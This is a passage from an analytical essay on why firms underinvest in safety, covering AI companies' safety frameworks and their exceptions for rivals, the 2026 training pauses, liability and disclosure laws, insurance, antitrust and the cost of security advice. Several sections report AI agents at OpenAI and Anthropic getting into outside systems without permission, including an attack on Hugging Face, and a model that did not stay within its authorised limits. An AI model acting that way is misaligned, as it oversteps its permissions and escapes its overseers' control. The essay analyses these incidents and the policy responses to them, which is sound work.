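| Training models to follow instructions and refuse some requests | 10% |

The company could honestly report that it spends 3, 7, 15 or 25 percent on safety, depending on how many of these rows it includes. It could also raise the reported share the next year by including another row. A company preparing to sell shares might prefer to report a large share to some audiences and a small one to others.

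A more useful question is what the company would still fund if it cared only about this year's sales. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, so the company would probably keep most of the spending in the last row. If competition crowds out safety work that customers cannot see, the loss should appear in the 3 percent spent on concealed objectives, and it could easily go unnoticed in the 25 percent total.

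### Has competition crowded safety out?

A company's safety work can grow even while competition holds it back. If a company's total computing power grows from 100 to 1,000 units and the amount it uses for safety grows from 10 to 40, safety work gets four times as much computing power, but its share falls from 10 to 4 percent. Neither figure shows whether competition limited safety work, because with less competition the company might have used 100 units for safety, or it might have found good uses for only 40.

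To prove that rivalry caused cuts to safety work, researchers would need to know whether the same company cut hidden safety work more than visible work when a rival caught up, and whether it restored that work when it regained a comfortable lead. They would also have to rule out more efficient methods as the reason for the cut. A record of requests for time and chips, with the date and reason for each refusal, would be better evidence than an annual percentage. If refusals became more common in the weeks after a competitor's release, rivalry would be a likely cause.

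No company has published such records. The reports about o3 come closest, because they describe both a rushed test and pressure from particular rivals. But OpenAI was also automating its tests, and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts the testers made on GPT-4 and o3. The Superalignment dispute is better evidence that product work was taking chips from safety work than that competition was the cause, because a monopolist with a popular chatbot and too few chips would also be tempted to use them for paying customers.

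In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI moved computing power to safety while competition was intense, so competition had not prevented this work. If the New York Times' account is right, employees had asked for better monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company provided the computing power only afterwards. The monitoring would then fit the definition of long-horizon work that a company knew how to do but put off. Chen blames the known escapes on a few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped, while a spokesperson said the company recognised that it needed to move faster on security. Neither explanation shows whether managers had feared falling behind rivals, wanted quicker results or underestimated the danger.

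In September, Amodei and Altman agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. If evaluators can read a company's internal requests for computing power as well as test its finished models, they could see which safety projects it turned down and what it used the chips for instead.

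## What AI companies did with their promises to slow down

Evaluators with that kind of access could also check whether a company keeps its written promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers have published *safety frameworks*, policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, tests or halts. A company can use a framework to commit to stopping before it knows how far behind its rivals that would leave it. Anthropic and OpenAI both later added exceptions for cases where a rival does not stop.

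### The promises and their exceptions

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), much as biologists sort laboratories by how dangerous their germs are. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

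The promise had an emergency exception from the start. After consulting governments, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if someone like a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a much wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to a risk that already existed. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

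Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, but its policy lacked the detailed tests meant to show when a model was approaching ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Writing the tests would have been a much smaller burden than pausing, so fear of rivals is a weak explanation for this lapse. Researchers may not have known how to test for dangers that no model had yet posed.

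Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are public goals it grades its own progress against, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and what it has done about them. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

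Anthropic defended the change in its new policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

That is a good argument against a two-year pause, which might leave a company with neither a leading model nor the revenue to build one, but a poor argument against a pause of a few weeks. It also relies on each company's judgement that its rivals are less careful, which most companies are inclined to believe. A pause by one company can still help, since restraining one lab in Gan's main scenario produced about a quarter of the benefit of restraining all three. The new condition removed the promise where it would have mattered most, because a company with a comfortable lead could already pause without giving up much.

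OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to publicly admit that it was making the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

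Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous system with a 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, but not to 3. If the rival later dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The last condition therefore keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's but sets no fixed minimum. The condition about overall risk is stricter as written, but it becomes easier to meet once the rival's system is available, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the rival's system instead. The requirement to announce the change may be the best protection, since customers and regulators would at least know about it.

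### Calls to slow down

The companies began calling for a slower pace a few months after Anthropic dropped its promise. In early June 2026, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, but it did not pause on its own. Four days later, according to The Next Web, it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark.

In July, staff at the leading companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described it as a call for "greater coordination on pacing" and said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. Signing required little of them and bound no company. Even so, such a signal from a rival's staff could help if the companies are in a stag hunt, though it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

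In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he argued for this because AI was helping to build better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to let in independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and the United States to seek cooperation with China. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to letting in the evaluators.

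Altman replied that companies should act without waiting for a law and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought the older frameworks focused on finished models and neglected the dangers of developing them. OpenAI had therefore begun writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

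### What the companies held back

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. The table lists the year's main slowdowns. Its details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The Mythos dates come from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critic's blog, Tech Trenches.

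| When in 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | Tests of the model's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | An incident |
| Summer | Anthropic paused some training, and its product teams stopped developing new features | Incidents |
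| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

Amodei announced the November delay on the 30th, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the company had acted "proactively", not in response to an incident or a credible fear of one, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

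Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, so safety researchers get to use each new model first. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says the pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

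### What the slowdowns cost

How much a slowdown costs a company, and when, depends on which stage of work it delays. Withholding a finished model loses sales immediately, while a company that delays pretraining can keep selling its existing models and takes the loss months later, when the next model is late. A manager judged on this year's results would find delaying pretraining much easier to accept.

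Withholding Mythos was of the first kind. Amodei later wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was judging his own company's sacrifice, but his estimate is plausible because rivals had months to catch up. Anthropic still remained competitive. When it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, the model was briefly the clear leader among those publicly available.

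OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work over the summer. If they all stayed for three months, they spent fewer than 40 engineer-years on it, compared with about 1,350 for Microsoft's interruption in 2002. The comparison leaves out the features that other product teams stopped developing, and Anthropic is a much younger company.

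Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The loss looks smaller in Gan's model. If one of three evenly matched labs fell six weeks behind, its chance of winning would drop from 33 to 31 percent, given the value he assumes for a head start. Nobody has measured that value, and the real loss depends on whether customers change suppliers over a few weeks' difference in quality.

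Amodei acknowledged in his notes that Anthropic was still doing smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company working at twice its old speed would still average about 1.8 times its old speed over a year if it made no progress for six weeks.

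Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors were not alarmed by the delay. The rise does not show that they welcomed it, because the company had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, so attentive investors knew. Tech Trenches adds that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them that day, which forced index funds to buy.

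### What outsiders could check

A training pause is much harder for outsiders to check than a withheld release. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It thinks the company is using safety to promote itself, but still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is useful evidence that a delay occurred, but not that it lasted six weeks longer than the work required.

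METR's researchers might have been able to confirm the date. But their review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, before the planned start of pretraining, and the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised. He attributes this partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Because companies guard the secrets that give them a lead, they have difficulty proving that they have held back.

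Another problem with the 14-day wait is that someone has to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a better way of finding a model's errors could help researchers make it both safer and more capable. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he did not say anyone would check which projects had used a new model during the two weeks.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a non-profit that works on AI standards, thought the summer's pauses were a good first step. But he told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic came closer to this with the engineers it moved to other work in the summer. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work, so managers could not just declare that enough time had passed. Outsiders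 could have checked whether the teams met the criteria if Anthropic had published the criteria and the results.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Such secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To help create a common measure of progress, OpenAI began publishing its models' perplexity, which it considers commercially sensitive.

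Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The companies could agree, for example, not to go below a certain perplexity until they could show that they could still monitor their models. They would first have to agree on the test texts and the calculation, because a model's perplexity may be far lower on children's stories than on physics papers. Perplexity would also miss abilities that a model gains from later training on tasks such as hacking, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

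### What rivals did next

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development.

AI companies kept releasing new models. Ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last more than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its training delay. In China, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI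 and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during its training delay, though it limited Mythos to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing."

A company can slow its training and still release a model it finished earlier, so these launches do not prove that the promises to slow down were false. They also don't show that rivals would have moved more slowly if Anthropic had waited longer. But they are far from the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

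OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so neither needed the other's example to pause. On 30 November OpenAI supported limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, under which companies must demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. It did not announce a matching delay or say where the first threshold should be.

### Whether the price had fallen

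These slowdowns suggest that AI companies can show restraint even under competition. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing fiercely, yet both withheld models or stopped work that might have brought in a great deal of money. The slowdowns are still consistent with the weaker claim that competition makes delays fewer and shorter. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a delay if it removes enough danger, and six delays in a year could be far fewer than the companies would have chosen without rivals.

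Another possibility is that companies slow down only after something makes it more worthwhile for them. In the inequality *w* × *b* > *c* + *d*, an incident raises *b*, the benefit to the company, because a second one could bring lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. A regulator's threat also raises *b*. If a rival slows down too, *d* falls because the company has less business to lose.

The three training pauses before November fit this explanation. Each followed an incident, although OpenAI's 30 November statement described its September pause as safety and security work and did not mention the incident that preceded it. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to classify. Their makers held them back because of test results, as the early safety frameworks intended, before a general release had hurt anyone. But a company might also withhold a dangerous model out of self-interest if it expected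 to be blamed for the damage.

The November delay is the best case against the explanation based on what companies stand to lose by slowing down. Amodei reported no incident, and Google was still releasing models. Even so, Anthropic may have had unusually little to lose, since any losses would come later and smaller-scale research continued. Political conditions may also have mattered. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that wanted to influence new laws had a reason to show restraint first, whether or not those laws would protect it from smaller competitors, as critics allege.

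Anthropic's waiting period more directly indicates the effect of competition. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for just under a quarter of the time before the next one was finished. A 60-day wait would keep it out for that entire time, so the company would always be doing that research with an older model.

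Reuters saw the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, and the gap is hard to explain without competition. If Anthropic could wait 60 days without losing ground, it would have little reason to wait less than it recommends for everyone. Some of the gap may have other causes. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and a law might need a longer wait because some companies would use the time badly. Still, Amodei proposed a shorter wait for his company alone than for all companies together, as the theory of racing predicts.

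Telling the two explanations apart would require a case where a company slowed down despite having a lot to lose by it. The clearest case would be a company that withheld a finished product while its rivals carried on, even though it was already behind, with no recent incident and no new law in prospect. If companies slow down only when they are ahead or have just had an incident, the better explanation is that they do so when they have little to lose. A pause that ends as soon as public attention fades, with the security work unfinished, would suggest that the company paused because it feared blame.

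Anthropic's delay could provide such a case in January. If OpenAI or Google releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends the delay because its security work is incomplete, it will be hard to explain the decision by saying that Anthropic had little to lose. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because Anthropic would start then whether it had finished the work or feared falling behind. Outsiders could tell which reason applied only if the company had recorded beforehand what it needed to finish and let an evaluator check the result.

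## What has made firms spend more on safety

If a firm starts doing safety work after its incentives change, the old incentives were probably part of the reason for the delay. Governments, card networks, insurers and large customers have tried to change firms' incentives. The best evidence comes from older industries, because most rules for AI are too new to have measurable effects.

### Making someone pay

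Liability moves a loss from the victim to a firm that could have prevented it. In the earlier delay example, the vendor would do the work once it bore more than a third of its customers' losses.

Anderson compared cash-machine fraud in countries with different rules on who pays for it. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless until widespread fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A security budget can therefore be a poor measure of whether an incentive works. Anderson gives no figures, and the countries may have differed in other ways that affected fraud.

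American card networks later provided a better-measured case. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The networks then made the shop pay if the real card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. Visa reported that the number of shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018, and that counterfeit fraud fell by 76 percent at shops that had upgraded. Visa was promoting the change, and some shops would have bought new readers anyway. But the networks postponed the rule for fuel pumps until April 2021, and many stations kept their old readers in the meantime. Criminals also turned to online purchases, where the chip doesn't prevent fraud.

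The networks could apply this rule easily because they had records of which shop had accepted which card. Blame for a software attack is harder to prove, since the attacker, the vendor and a customer who ignored a patch may all have contributed. One answer is to charge whoever can most easily prevent the harm. Anderson describes Hal Varian's proposal that network operators should pay for floods of hostile traffic from their networks. The operators would then press their users to install protection, or supply it themselves.

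The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide a security update needed to keep the product safe.

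Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damaged property or lost private data, so a hospital cannot use it to recover revenue lost to a ransomware attack. Liability law also cannot make a company pay more than it owns, which makes it weakest against the largest disasters. It has less effect on impatient managers too, because claims may arrive years after the decisions that led to them.

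### Duties that apply before the sale

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers face the consequences of neglecting security much sooner. From 11 December 2027, they may sell software and connected devices in the EU only if the products meet the Act's security requirements. These include no known exploitable flaws at the time of sale, secure default settings, and security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act's timetable set an earlier start date of 11 September 2026 for reporting duties. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

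A manager who would ignore a lawsuit that is years away is unlikely to ignore a ban on sales next quarter. The Act also sets a common rule within Europe. But manufacturers of most ordinary products may assess their own compliance, and the Act largely excludes services that people use only through a website. People also disagreed about how it should treat open-source software.

Evidence from American healthcare suggests that compulsory security work may achieve less than voluntary work. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) found that organisations had fewer security failures if they invested before a breach instead of after one. The benefit was smaller when regulation had required the investment. Organisations that invest voluntarily may care more about security, so the comparison doesn't show that the rules were useless.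 The result fits the prediction that a firm whose buyers are indifferent to security will do little beyond what inspectors check.

### Making failures public

California's breach-notification law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States to require companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Other states adopted similar laws at different times, so researchers could compare states before and after. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. Some of that reduction may have come from customers watching their accounts after a warning, rather than from companies improving their security.

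Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to encrypt it. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password from misusing the data, and a hospital that relies on encryption may take less care in other ways.

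Several American states now require disclosure from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft federal bill would have moved all three states' rules to the federal level.

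California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI every 14 minutes under its computing contract. The law therefore has to work mainly through publicity. It also gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because they must follow them and promising less reduces their legal risk.

State laws are also vulnerable to federal pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Trump administration has tried to override them through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Colorado nevertheless replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

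### Insurers and large buyers

An insurer that pays for breaches has reason to demand better security. It also charges a premium every year, so its clients must budget now for a loss that may be a decade away. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, insurers began asking many clients for multi-factor authentication before offering cover. The security company Sophos surveyed IT professionals in 2022 and found that 97 percent of organisations with cyber insurance had changed their defences to improve their insurance position. Sophos sells such defences, and its survey did not measure whether the changes prevented attacks.

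Insurers had been much less demanding before. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined policies filed with American state regulators and found that some insurers charged a flat rate, or one based on the client's size, with little adjustment for the client's security. An insurer that asks for too much can lose the client to one that asks for less.

Most of this pressure falls on companies that use software, not the vendors that write it. Insurers can also exclude a risk they cannot price. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the AI company to bear its own losses, but it also means no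 insurer will inspect the company's work.

A large customer can demand evidence that a small one would not get. After the 2023 email intrusion, American officials pressed Microsoft to stop charging extra for the kind of logs that had exposed the attack. Microsoft agreed that July to give ordinary customers more of them. The government's buying power and the publicity probably both helped.

Broader purchasing rules have a weaker record. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the security controls their contracts required. From 2022, federal policy called for software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but the White House budget office withdrew that policy in January 2026 and let each agency decide whether to require attestations. Large buyers can also discourage security, as the federal government did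 in Harris's account of Microsoft's sign-in flaw.

### Audits without a speed limit

Purchasing and insurance affect one company at a time, whereas the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, sets out the same precautions for six: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not limit how fast anyone develops AI or require the companies to publish the audits.

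In Gan's model, such audits don't remove each lab's reason to race, but they could still make AI safer. If they made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

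Audits may do more if labs can react to one another, which they cannot do in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could help sustain pacing by showing each company that its rivals were holding back.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety with each other for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, compared the talks to cooperation among airlines and said the companies did not need an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow one, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

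The two positions may be compatible. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Bloomberg report, says the talks are about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow development. Companies can warn each other about a new kind of attack without harming customers, but agreeing to delay their next models would deprive customers of products that competition would have given them. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent that kind of harm.

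An American precedent makes the second kind of agreement risky, because the case for pacing AI is close to an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

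In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert cited this case as a reason to doubt that regulators could weigh safety against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

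AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

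#### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption in July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a way for companies to share information and defend themselves against Chinese espionage. But the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce listed dangers, including weapons development, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harm.

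Before they began, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the danger and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

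Suppose two companies agreed not to train a larger model until they could monitor it reliably. The bill would protect them if safety was their only real purpose. But a pause also saves each company money and spares it from competing for a while, so they could lose that protection over one executive's email welcoming a break from price cuts. Careful lawyers might still advise against the pause. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, published by the House Rules Committee, would have offered even less certainty, because companies would have lost their immunity if the attorney general or the FTC decided they were acting in bad faith.

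Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December.

### What Congress had done by December

Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier AI by 1 December 2026. The leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Otherwise the bill, like the Accord, would let each company decide how fast to develop AI.

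The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties in several of these areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

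In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different approach, a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could also test the models. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, described the proposal as unlikely to pass because Donald Trump had suggested that existing law was enough.

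Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must introduce them again. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, well short of the two thirds they would need to override a veto.

### Which cause each remedy reaches

The table matches these remedies to the three explanations for postponed work.

| Remedy | Buyers do not pay for safety | Boards judge managers too soon | Rivals punish delay |
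|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Charges the firm for other people's losses, up to what it owns | Does little, because claims arrive years later | Helps if every competitor faces the same law |
| Duties before sale | Require work that buyers never asked for | Bring the penalty forward to the day of sale | Remove the advantage of skipping required work in that market |
| Disclosure and audits | Help buyers compare products, but help strangers only indirectly | Bring some bad news forward | Leave the prize for speed, but can help rivals trust each other |
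| Insurance and procurement | Give some buyers a reason to demand security | Put future losses into this year's premium or contract | Do little |
| An agreement to slow down | Leaves buyers as indifferent as before | Leaves managers' pay and deadlines as they were | Removes the pressure among the firms that join |

The explanation based on buyers has the strongest evidence, because shops bought chip readers once they had to pay for fraud that someone else used to pay for. None of these remedies changes how long a board waits before judging its managers. Insurance and sales bans work around short-term incentives by making neglect expensive sooner, while changes to executives' pay, such as Microsoft's, address those incentives directly.

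The explanation that competition holds back safety work has not had a comparable test in AI. A rule or agreement that slowed every leading developer would provide one, if outsiders could see whether companies used the extra months to do safety work the rule did not require or to add features.

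## The serious objections to safety work

A rule or payment that makes companies do more safety work helps only if the work is worth doing. Critics argue that some safety work costs more than it saves, and that some makes people less safe. Each argument depends on a factual claim that evidence could disprove.

### When protection costs more than the harm

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought that security experts exaggerated the benefits of their advice and treated people's time as free. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he estimated the cost of Americans guarding against phishing by checking web addresses. He valued time at twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each of the country's 180 million online adults was worth $2.6 billion. If they spent a minute a day each on checking, it would cost $15.9 billion a year, while phishers stole about $60 million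 a year, or 33 cents per online adult.

Phishing victims lose time as well as money. About 0.37 percent of users fell for phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each spent ten hours sorting out the damage, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Checking addresses would take each user 365 minutes a year, so the advice would waste 164 times as much time as phishing did, even if it stopped every attack. Herley concluded that people who ignored such advice were being rational, not lazy.

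He proposed that the burden of following advice should be smaller than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Experts often describe the worst case instead. For phishing, a victim's loss is about 270 times the average loss per user.

Herley's costs are high because every user has to repeat the work every day. Suppose a vendor spends $20 million once on a sign-in method that phishers can't defeat and that takes users no extra time. That is 11 cents for each of the 180 million users, and the method pays for itself within a year if it prevents a third of the thefts. Herley's arithmetic is therefore an argument against giving users daily chores, but it can support secure design.

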